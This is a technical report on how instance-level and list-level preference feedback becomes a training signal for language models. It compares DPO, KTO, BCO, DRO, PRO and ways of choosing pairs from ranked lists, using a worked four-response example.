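# Instance-level and list-level feedback in preference optimisation of language models

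## Kinds of preference feedback and how they become a training signal

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of its responses are better. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. The stage exists largely because many people who could not write a good answer to a difficult question can still tell which of two answers is better.

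A judgement may concern one response, two responses or a whole list, and developers may use the judgements separately or together. *Instance-level feedback* is used one item at a time, where an item is one rated response or one pair. *List-level feedback* covers three or more responses to the same prompt, used together in one loss term or one update. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and an update is one small change to the model's parameters that lowers it. The number of responses judged together is the list size, K.

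### From a reward to a score

A user sends a *prompt*, x, and the language model returns a *response*, y. The model gives every possible response a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally one that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

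The older recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They trained a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y), and they fitted it to comparisons made by human labellers. What connects the numbers to the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model: the chance that one response beats another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning. With the reward model in hand, they trained the policy on what amounts to this objective:

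maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Without the penalty, training would move the policy towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the rewards are unreliable. The policy could also end up giving the same high-reward answer repeatedly.

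This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution into a training method. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving for the reward gives

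r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

and the last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts one reward from another. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. What remains is the *score*, or implicit reward:

s(y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

A developer can compute s with one pass through each model, and can therefore fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this for pairs. Every score is zero at the start of training because the policy and the reference model are then identical. Z(x) cancels only between responses to the same prompt, so a loss on one response at a time has to account for the missing constant in another way.

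### The four-response example

Take one prompt and four responses, part of the way through training.

| Response | Quality label | Current score s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The correct order according to the labels is A, B, C, D. The scores give the order B, A, C, D, so the model wrongly ranks B above A but gets the other five pairwise comparisons right.

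The two columns are on different scales. A label of 0.9 is a judgement of quality, while a score of 0.5 measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If β is 0.1, A's score of 0.5 means that the response is now e^5, or about 148, times as probable as it was under the reference model. B is about 22,000 times as probable, which for a response of 200 tokens is an average increase of about 5% per token.

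Different losses applied to this table will try to move the scores in different ways, and the *push* on a response measures how. It is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that response's score, −∂L/∂s. A positive push means that raising the score would lower the loss. Because the reference model is frozen, the direction of a plain gradient step is

the sum over responses of push × β × ∇log π(y|x)

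where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The push is thus the weight each response gets in the update. It isn't a guarantee of where the score ends up, since all four responses share the same parameters and a step that favours A may drag B along with it.

### What annotators give

Feedback on these four responses could take any of the forms below.

| Form of feedback | Example | Possible answers | Comparisons it settles |
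|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or thumbs-up | "A: 0.9" | depends on the scale | none alone |
| Choice between two | A over B | 2 | 1 |
| Best of four | A | 4 | 3 |
| Top-2 list | A, then B | 12 | 5 |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | 24 | 6 |

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) treats all the forms below the first row as cases of one task, in which an annotator sees a set of candidates and names the best k in order. When k = 1, this is the ordinary pairwise choice if there are two candidates and a best-of-several choice if there are more. When k equals the number of candidates, it is a full ranking.

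Ratings are absolute, so a thumbs-up for A is usable even if nobody ever looks at B. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) include in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, trains on such good-or-bad labels. A full set of ratings also shows how far apart the responses are. In the example, B and C are nearly tied while C and D are far apart, and the ranking A, B, C, D loses that information. But ratings are noisy. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, points out that annotators use scales inconsistently and drift towards the middle. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the most common practice is to reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected response, which discards how far apart the responses were.

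Asking only for a choice between two responses may lose little information, judging by one analysis. The same survey of feedback types examines HelpSteer3, a dataset with preferences, scores and written comments, and finds that the binary preference already holds most of the information needed to recover the annotators' aggregated preference. Scores and comments add a modest amount. But the target was itself a preference, which favours preference data, and the survey acknowledges that more specific aims need richer feedback. The analysis did not cover rankings of many responses.

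### Who supplies it

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt. This let them collect comparisons faster, because a labeller who has read the prompt once can judge several responses to it. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. These are not very reliable, though, because labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If that rate held for every pair, a second labeller would reverse about ten of the 36. Long lists are also tiring to rank, which is one reason annotators often rank only the top few or sort responses into tiers.

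People also give feedback unintentionally in logged conversations with a deployed model. For code and some other tasks, a test suite can mark a response as right or wrong.

Most of the remaining feedback comes from models. A trained reward model can rate any number of sampled responses, so labelling a list of eight takes little more effort than labelling a pair. The alternative is a *model judge*, a general language model given the prompt, two responses and instructions on how to choose between them. Lambert notes that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks for that task. Both kinds of label are cheap, but they may carry the labelling model's biases into the policy.

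What the evidence on lists shows depends on whether people or a model supplied the labels. Few public datasets keep human rankings of whole lists, so researchers who want list-level data usually create their own. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt for their main experiments, used a reward model to estimate the chance that each would beat each of the others, and averaged those chances into one label between 0 and 1 for each response. The labels in the four-response example are of this type. A gain measured on such data shows that a method makes good use of a reward model's labels, but not that it would make equally good use of human ones.

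### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

The terms for the ways of turning this feedback into a training signal come from web search, where engineers in the 2000s trained systems to order documents by relevance to a query. Liu (2009), in a tutorial on this field, called "learning to rank", divides its methods into three approaches. A pointwise method predicts the relevance of each document by itself, as a regression or classification problem. A pairwise method learns which of two documents should come first. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* describes two pairwise losses. RankSVM uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the better document leads by a fixed margin, and RankNet uses a logistic loss, which shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued against the pairwise approach because ranking is a prediction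 about a list. They proposed the listwise method ListNet, which compares a probability distribution derived from the model's scores with one derived from the correct labels. (They called the whole list an "instance", the reverse of the usage here.) Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, introduced ListMLE, whose loss is the negative log-probability of the correct ordering under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. Liu and colleagues applied this scheme to language models by treating the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents and s as the relevance score. Under this mapping, DPO is RankNet's loss with a list size of two.

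### The annotation, the loss term and the mini-batch

"Listwise" is used to describe three aspects of a training run: what the annotator gave, what one term of the loss depends on, and what one mini-batch (the group of examples behind a single update) contains. These can vary independently, and conflating them causes much confusion.

InstructGPT's reward model, the standard case, was trained on rankings of up to nine responses. Its loss was pairwise, with one Bradley–Terry term for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs in a ranking of K responses. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, so each response could appear in K−1 separate updates, and the model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They then kept all the comparisons from a prompt together as one batch element and divided their summed loss by the number of pairs. This stopped the overfitting, considerably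 improved validation accuracy, and reduced computation because each response needed only one pass through the network. The annotation and the form of the pairwise loss terms stayed the same. In this report's terminology, the shuffled version was instance-level feedback and the grouped version was list-level feedback with a pairwise loss.

That loss is still pairwise despite the grouping and averaging, as the four-response example shows. If C's score rises from 0 to 2 and nothing else changes, the logistic term for the pair "A beats B" still pushes B down by 0.62, because the term contains only the scores of A and B. C's score affects only the pairs that include C, however many pairs one averages. By contrast, a single term for "A is the best of the four", in which each response's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^s, pushes B down by 0.46 at first but by only 0.22 after C's score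 rises, because C then takes a larger share of the probability. This second loss is listwise because the push on B depends on the scores of the whole list.

The form of the annotation doesn't determine the form of the loss either. Liu pointed out that in web search, the same judgements can yield labels for any of the three approaches. In the LiPO experiments, the raw judgements were pairwise, the labels were attached to single responses, and the losses were of all three types. Tang and Feng observe that in many academic studies, a reward model scores several responses and the researchers train on only the highest and lowest, the *best-versus-worst pair*. Comparing that practice with a listwise loss changes both the loss and the number of responses it uses. The LiPO experiments avoid this by applying the pairwise losses to every pair in the list.

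The form of a loss's formula also doesn't reliably show whether the loss is pairwise or listwise. The loss that Liu and colleagues recommend is listwise, even though it is written as a sum over pairs. Each pair's weight depends on where its two responses stand in the model's current ranking of the list, so a change in C's score can alter the weight on the pair A and B.

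## Learning from one rated response at a time

Most feedback on a deployed language model concerns a single response. A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with no second answer for comparison. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang et al., 2024) argues that such records are potentially orders of magnitude more plentiful than paired comparisons, which usually come from paid raters. Pairs also get harder to judge as models improve, because the rater has to choose between two strong answers.

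Learning from one response at a time is difficult because the constant β · log Z(x), which cancels out of DPO, remains in the loss. A response should become more probable than it was under the reference model if its reward exceeds this constant, and less probable if its reward is below it. This baseline is high for prompts the reference model already answers well and low for prompts it answers badly. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain it.

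### Two plain regression losses

The crudest option is to assume a baseline. Liu and colleagues included two losses of this kind in the LiPO experiments. For a label ψ between 0 and 1, they are

squared error: (ψ − s)²

sigmoid cross-entropy: −ψ · log σ(s) − (1 − ψ) · log(1 − σ(s))

Squared error is smallest when the score equals the label. Cross-entropy is smallest when σ(s) equals the label, so a label of 0.5 goes with a score of zero, and lower labels go with negative scores. The pushes are 2(ψ − s) and ψ − σ(s). On the four-response example they come to:

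| Response | Label | Score | Push, squared error | Push, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.80 | +0.28 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.60 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.0 | +1.20 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.5 | +1.20 | −0.28 |
| Sum | | | +2.60 | +0.07 |

Squared error raises the probability of D, the worst response, as strongly as that of C. No label is negative, so this loss never targets a probability below the reference model's for any response. Cross-entropy does better because it raises A, lowers D and leaves B almost unchanged.

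The cross-entropy pushes sum to +0.07. A loss that depends only on differences between scores doesn't change when all four scores rise together, so its pushes always sum to zero and it cannot control the overall level. A pointwise loss can control that level, which is useful for stopping the probability of good responses from falling, a common side effect of training on comparisons. However, the absolute values of the labels then matter too.

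### Harsh raters and hard prompts

Suppose the rater had given each of the four responses 0.1 less. The ranking, and any update that uses only the ranking, would stay the same. But the cross-entropy pushes would become +0.18, −0.13, 0.00 and −0.38, and training would now lower the general level of the scores. If a dataset mixes harsh and lenient raters, the policy learns partly from which rater scored which response. A rater's offset is another constant that cancels only when the same person judges both members of a pair.

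Hard prompts cause the same problem. If every available answer to a difficult coding question is poor, the best one may still get a thumbs-down, and training then makes it less probable even though the alternatives are worse. Meanwhile, a mediocre answer to an easy question can get a thumbs-up and become more probable.

Rescaling the ratings helps a little. Richemond and colleagues standardise theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset, which fixes the overall scale but leaves the differences between raters and between prompts. Rescaling each rater's scores separately would correct for differences between raters, provided the developer knows who rated what and the raters saw similar mixes of responses. Correcting for hard prompts requires a better baseline.

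### KTO: a baseline from the mini-batch

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their loss from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. In that theory people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less to them. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization applies this to responses with a good-or-bad label. In terms of the score s, the loss on one response is

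if good: λ_D · [1 − σ(s − βz₀)]

if bad: λ_U · [1 − σ(βz₀ − s)]

where z₀ is the reference point, and λ_D and λ_U weight the good and bad examples. In principle z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is an average of log(π/π_ref). A good response therefore reduces the loss only to the extent that its own ratio rises above that average. If the policy raises its score in some blunt way that raises other scores too, z₀ goes up as well and nothing is gained.

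Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so KTO estimates z₀ from the examples already in memory:

1. Take a microbatch of m examples (the part of a mini-batch that the hardware processes at once).
2. Match each prompt with the next example's response, giving (x₁, y₂), (x₂, y₃) and so on round to (x_m, y₁).
3. Average log(π/π_ref) over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.
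4. Use the result as z₀ for every example in the microbatch, without passing gradients through it.

The mismatch is deliberate because annotators often chose the labelled responses for being very good or very bad, which makes the ratios for those responses unrepresentative. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but computing it takes only one extra forward pass.

Even KTO doesn't compute an update from one example alone. It needs at least two examples in a microbatch because its reference point, z₀, depends on the examples there. In the four-response example, suppose A, B and C are labelled good, D is labelled bad, and both weights are 1. If βz₀ is 0, the pushes are +0.24, +0.20, +0.25 and −0.24. If a different set of examples in the microbatch brings βz₀ to 1, the push on D shrinks to −0.15, because D lies well below the new reference point, and the push on B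 grows to +0.25. The loss still counts as pointwise because it treats z₀ as a fixed number and doesn't involve any other response to the same prompt.

The KTO gradient is largest when a response's score is at the reference point, and it shrinks as the score moves away in either direction. A response labelled good but given a very low score therefore produces almost no update under KTO, whereas it produces a large one under cross-entropy. KTO's small update helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the label is right and the example is merely hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data when underfitting is a risk.

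For unbalanced data, they recommend choosing the weights so that λ_D times the number of good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones and λ_U at 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on this loss for code generation.

### BCO: a shift and a reweighting

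Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, showed that plain cross-entropy on good and bad labels is closely related to DPO. Let a good response have score a and a bad response to the same prompt have score b. Then

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^b) = 1 + e^(−(a−b)) + e^(−a) + e^b

The logarithm of the left side is the cross-entropy loss on the two labels, and the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The cross-entropy loss is therefore always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

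The gap comes from the last two terms. Subtracting a constant δ from both scores leaves the DPO loss unchanged, and the gap is smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. For the misranked pair "A beats B", setting δ to 0.75 lowers the cross-entropy from 1.79 to 1.65, while the DPO loss stays at 0.97. In unpaired data the midpoint for each prompt is unknown, so Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses a moving average of the midpoint between the good and bad examples' average scores. Jung and colleagues call this the *reward shift*.

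A single δ for all prompts cannot separate bad responses from hard prompts. Jung and colleagues describe a deployed assistant that writes well and codes badly, so its thumbs-ups come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-downs mostly from coding prompts. They train a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, the probability that it came from the thumbs-up data. BCO then multiplies the loss on each bad example by the corresponding odds, so a bad answer counts for little if its prompt is of a kind that rarely earns a thumbs-up.

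One test of BCO used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four rated responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. The training data had extra good examples from one group of tasks and extra bad examples from another, and the share of the data with both labels for the same prompt varied. When that share was a quarter, KTO did worse than the starting model on the tasks with mostly bad examples, and so did BCO without the reweighting. Full BCO did better than the starting model. In a separate test with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, the win rate against GPT-3.5 was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the reweighting and 16.2% with both. A drawback of the reweighting is that the policy learns least from complaints about the things it does worst.

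### A baseline for each prompt

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, learns the baseline. A second network, the *value function* V(x), predicts it from the prompt, and both networks train on

½ · (r(x, y) − V(x) − s(y))²

When the loss reaches its minimum, V(x) equals β · log Z(x) and the policy is optimal for the original objective. This solution is unique if the data cover every response the reference model could give.

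With the example's labels as rewards, the V that best fits the four responses is the average of r − s, which is 0.325. The pushes are then +0.075, −0.625, +0.275 and +0.275. They sum to zero, so with several responses to a prompt and a perfectly fitted V, this pointwise loss behaves like a comparison. D still gets a positive push because its score has already fallen below the level that fits a label of 0.1. In real logs with one response per prompt, the network has to infer V(x) from similar prompts.

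In ordinary online reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline reduces noise, and leaving it out does not bias the update. This holds because the policy generates the responses itself, so the gradient of its log-probability averages to zero. Logged responses come from another model, so that average is generally not zero, and a missing or wrong baseline V(x) biases the update. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for assuming that one normalising constant fits every prompt in the batch. When they restricted DRO to a single value per batch, its win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%.

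DRO beat KTO on 63.4% of prompts with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and on 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value function, because DRO trained on the ratings themselves, while KTO received only a good or bad label based on whether the rating was above the batch average. Richemond and colleagues also describe their experiments as limited in scale and number of tasks.

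One can also calculate the baseline exactly, by changing the reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, first show why estimating Z(x) directly is hopeless: with normally distributed rewards and β at 0.1, a reasonable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples. They replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that have an equal or lower reward. For continuous rewards these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt, so Z has the same known value everywhere:

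Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

With β at 0.1, β · log Z is 0.77, so the target score for a response is its quantile minus 0.77. Roughly the top 23% of the reference model's responses should therefore become more probable, and the rest less probable. The best answer to a hard prompt now has a quantile near 1, however low its raw rating. A harsh rating scale makes no difference either, if the same rater or reward model judged all the responses to that prompt.

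The drawback is that someone has to sample and rate a set of reference responses for every prompt before training, and a log of thumbs-ups doesn't contain those. The loss is pointwise, but each label is a position in a list, as the LiPO labels are.

### Ratings and pairs in one loss

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, found a pointwise signal inside DPO itself. Take the pair "A beats B". DPO's push on A splits into two parts:

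1 − σ(s_A − s_B) = ½ + [½ − σ(s_A − s_B)]

0.62 = 0.50 + 0.12

The ½ comes from the label, and would be −½ if B had won. The part in brackets is the same whichever response won, and it pulls the two scores together.

Averaging the label part over all opponents gives each response a score equal to its chance of beating another response to the prompt, minus ½. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) can replace this score with one based on other kinds of feedback. A thumbs-up counts as +½ and a thumbs-down as −½ before centring, and a rating counts as its difference from the average rating. For the four labels in the example, those differences are +0.325, +0.125, +0.025 and −0.475.

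These pushes never shrink, so something must limit the scores. In DPO the bracketed part does this, but it limits only the gap between the two labelled responses, so both scores can still rise or fall together. Guo and colleagues extend the limit to every possible response by adding what they call a *hyper response*, a single item that represents all unlabelled responses. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so it can be computed without sampling. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so the hyper response's score normally stays close to zero and anchors the others. A coefficient α sets the strength of this restraint, and if α is too small, the loss may have no minimum.

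PRO allows an unusually direct comparison of paired and unpaired labels. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback pairs, and then on the same pairs split into separate good and bad examples. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares each answer with a fixed model's answer, PRO's length-adjusted win rate was 20.2% with the pairs and 20.5% with the split examples. DPO reached 18.4% and KTO 17.4%. Splitting the pairs did not measurably lower PRO's win rate, although each prompt still had both a good and a bad response in the data.

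They also discarded 99% of the good examples from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogue comparisons. With the β tuned on the full data, PRO's win rate was 5.6% and KTO's was 22.6%, and both models produced repetitive, meaningless text. Raising β did not fix this. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 increased PRO's win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it had reached with all the data. Discarding 99% of the bad examples instead did far less damage, with win rates of 48.9% for PRO and 48.3% for KTO before any retuning of α.

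### Single responses against pairs

In the original KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested unpaired feedback by splitting n pairs into 2n separate examples and training models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO performed about as well as DPO. Without fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better on the 7B and 30B Llama models, partly because DPO models that skipped this step tended to ramble. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's accuracy from 40.0% to 53.5%.

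KTO's gains didn't depend on pairs hidden in its training data. A KTO-trained Llama 7B still beat its DPO counterpart when 90% of the good examples were removed and λ_D was raised to 13.33. Keeping one response per prompt cut the OpenAssistant dataset by 72%. KTO trained on this smaller set had a win rate of 63.1%, against 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs. The error margins, just under four points each, overlap. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran most of these comparisons at DPO's usual learning rate, although they found that KTO works best at two to ten times that rate.

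Other groups got mixed results. Jung and colleagues found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic-HH. Guo and colleagues tried several values of β for each method and found KTO clearly ahead of DPO on the same dataset. The two studies also used different models and judges, so neither result is strong evidence about unpaired training in general.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) reports a more controlled test, in which models were trained on the same pairs with four pairwise and four pointwise losses, each tuned separately. The two types of loss performed similarly on an easy summarisation task with a 3B model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the pointwise losses. Every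 pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one on Mistral 7B.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the pushes from a pointwise loss don't sum to zero. The loss keeps moving the average score for a prompt even when the order is already right, which uses up capacity that could go towards fixing misranked responses. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it has too little for either job, so the gap appears on tasks of medium difficulty. They support this explanation with toy experiments and measurements on real data, but still present it as a hypothesis.

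However, the comparison covered only four pointwise losses, none of which has a baseline that varies with the prompt, and it left out KTO, BCO and DRO. Matrenok and colleagues, whose loss does have such a baseline, got the opposite result. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, their 8B model averaged 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL, which fits differences in reward between two responses. Their method also consistently did best in their chat experiments. It had extra rated samples from the reference model, so these results don't show that single ratings are as good as pairs. They do suggest that much of the pointwise losses' disadvantage comes from the missing baseline.

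## Learning from pairs, and cutting ranked lists into pairs

Training on pairs avoids the baseline problem, because comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant. But a developer who starts with a ranked list has to decide which pairs to take from it, and that choice changes the update considerably.

### From Bradley–Terry to the DPO loss

Suppose an annotator prefers response w (the winner) to response l (the loser). DPO turns that choice into a loss in three steps.

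1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the choice is σ(r(w) − r(l)).
2. Each reward equals s + β · log Z(x), with the policy in training standing in for the optimal one. The constant cancels, so r(w) − r(l) = s(w) − s(l).
3. Maximum likelihood makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the negative logarithm of their probability:

loss = −log σ(s(w) − s(l))

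In the four-response example, A and B have scores of 0.5 and 1.0. The model therefore gives the choice "A over B" a probability of σ(−0.5), or 0.38, and the loss is 0.97.

Losing the constant doesn't affect preferences. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions lead to the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, any reward function equals some policy's score s plus such an amount. Replacing the reward model with s therefore doesn't restrict which Bradley–Terry preferences the method can express.

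For one pair, the direction of a gradient step is

β · σ(s(l) − s(w)) · [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The factor σ(s(l) − s(w)) weights the pair by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. This weight is close to 1 for a badly misordered pair, ½ for a tie and close to 0 when the winner is far ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it.

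| Comparison | Gap in labels | Winner's lead in score | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| A over C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| A over D | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| B over C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| B over D | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| C over D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

A over B, the one misordered pair, has the largest weight. The other five still have some weight.

### Hinge losses: SLiC and RRHF

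A hinge loss ignores any pair whose winner is already far enough ahead. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used one with a margin δ:

max(0, δ − log π(w) + log π(l)) − λ · log π(target)

The last term trains the policy on a target response, such as one from the fine-tuning data. This keeps the policy close to where it started, so the method needs no reference model. Liu and colleagues' LiPO experiments used a variant that replaces the log-probabilities with s, sets the margin to 1 and drops the last term. In the example, every pair with a lead below 1 then gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. Summed over all six pairs, the pushes are +2 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D.

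*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) removed the margin, so only misordered pairs add to the loss. It compared responses by their average log-probability per token, summed the loss over all pairs in a list and added ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. With the example's scores, a hinge loss without a margin would penalise only the pair A over B.

Yuan and colleagues trained a model on lists of six responses, four sampled from the starting model and two from the dataset. It matched their reinforcement learning baseline, with both averaging a reward of −1.03. Sampling the four responses in a different way raised the average to −0.96, almost the same as the −0.97 they got by taking the best of four responses from the starting model. They concluded that the method mostly teaches a model to produce in one attempt what it previously needed several attempts to find.

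### Which pairs to take from a list

The most common choice is to pair the best response with the worst. For example, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them with another language model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The developers broke ties at random and allowed up to two rejected responses when several shared the lowest score. They also excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy would not learn to prefer a certain length.

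In the example, this leaves A over D, a pair the model already orders correctly. DPO pushes A by +0.27 and D by −0.27. B and C do not appear in the loss, so nothing in it corrects the misordering of A and B. B's score may still move up or down through the shared parameters.

Best-versus-random keeps A as the winner and draws the loser at random from the other three. The loser is B one time in three, and the update then addresses the mistake.

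A knockout tournament also produces pairs, and it needs less labelling. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to compare two responses and ran their samples through a bracket, which yields K−1 pairs from K responses. Eight samples need seven comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to judge every pair. If the judgements are consistent, the best two responses always meet, because every response except the winner loses once and only the best response can beat the second best.

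The remaining option is to use all K(K−1)/2 pairs. For the example, the DPO pushes under the four methods are:

| Method | Pairs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst | 1 | +0.27 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Best-versus-random, on average | 1 | +0.42 | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Tournament (A–B, C–D, then A–C) | 3 | +1.00 | −0.62 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| All pairs | 6 | +1.27 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.83 |

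The rows sum over different numbers of pairs, so the relative values within a row are more informative than their overall size. Using all pairs pushes A up strongly, and almost half of that push comes from the misordered pair. B loses to A but beats C and D, so its three pushes (−0.62, +0.27 and +0.18) nearly cancel. Best-versus-random pushes D less than it pushes any other response because D is already well behind A.

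Zhao and colleagues compared the tournament with a simpler procedure, in which they scored eight samples with a pointwise reward model and drew random pairs from them. The tournament version won 86.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 82.4% for the simpler one. The model that ran the tournament also judged these comparisons, which favours the tournament version. But human raters favoured it too. They preferred it to an earlier reinforcement learning model 66% of the time, and preferred the simpler version to that model 56% of the time. The two procedures differed in both the labelling model and the choice of pairs, so the test can't separate the effects of each.

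Sampling more responses per prompt makes the best-versus-worst pair more extreme, but doesn't necessarily improve the model trained on it. When Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples from 5 to as many as 200 per prompt in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, the win rates of their DPO models on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or eventually fell. To find better pairs, they took responses from seven positions in each prompt's reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They then trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings.

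The best rejected response was usually about two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than best-versus-worst. Responses that were too similar did much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% when one was one standard deviation above the mean and the other was two above. Xiao and colleagues suspected that best-versus-worst pairs caused overfitting, because they had the lowest training loss of the six pairings whose loss was tracked. Another explanation may be that the very worst of 200 samples is often bad in some obvious way, so the policy soon learns to avoid it and the pair's weight shrinks before the policy has learned anything subtler.

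In practice, they recommend taking the chosen response from all the samples and the rejected one, the response with the lowest reward, from a random five. They describe the lowest of five as an effective stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, however, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, so the recipe doesn't closely reproduce the pairing that performed best.

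Some developers skip the ranking altogether. Lambert describes how the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams independently took their chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. Both teams assumed the larger model's answer was better. This method is inexpensive, but it provides no comparisons between two good answers.

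### Why six pairs are not six judgements

Turning a ranking of four responses into six pairs makes the dataset look larger than it is. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. The three comparisons between neighbours in the ranking therefore determine all six pairs, and for nine responses, eight comparisons determine all 36. If six people each judged one pair, their answers could form 2⁶, or 64, patterns, but a ranking of four allows only 24 because it rules out cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

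Mistakes also spread from one pair to another. Suppose the annotator overlooks a serious error in D and ranks it first. The three pairs that prefer D to A, B and C are then all wrong, whereas six independent judges, one for each pair, would probably not have made the same mistake three times. Even with perfect labels, the pairs are not independent, because they share a prompt and reuse the same four texts.

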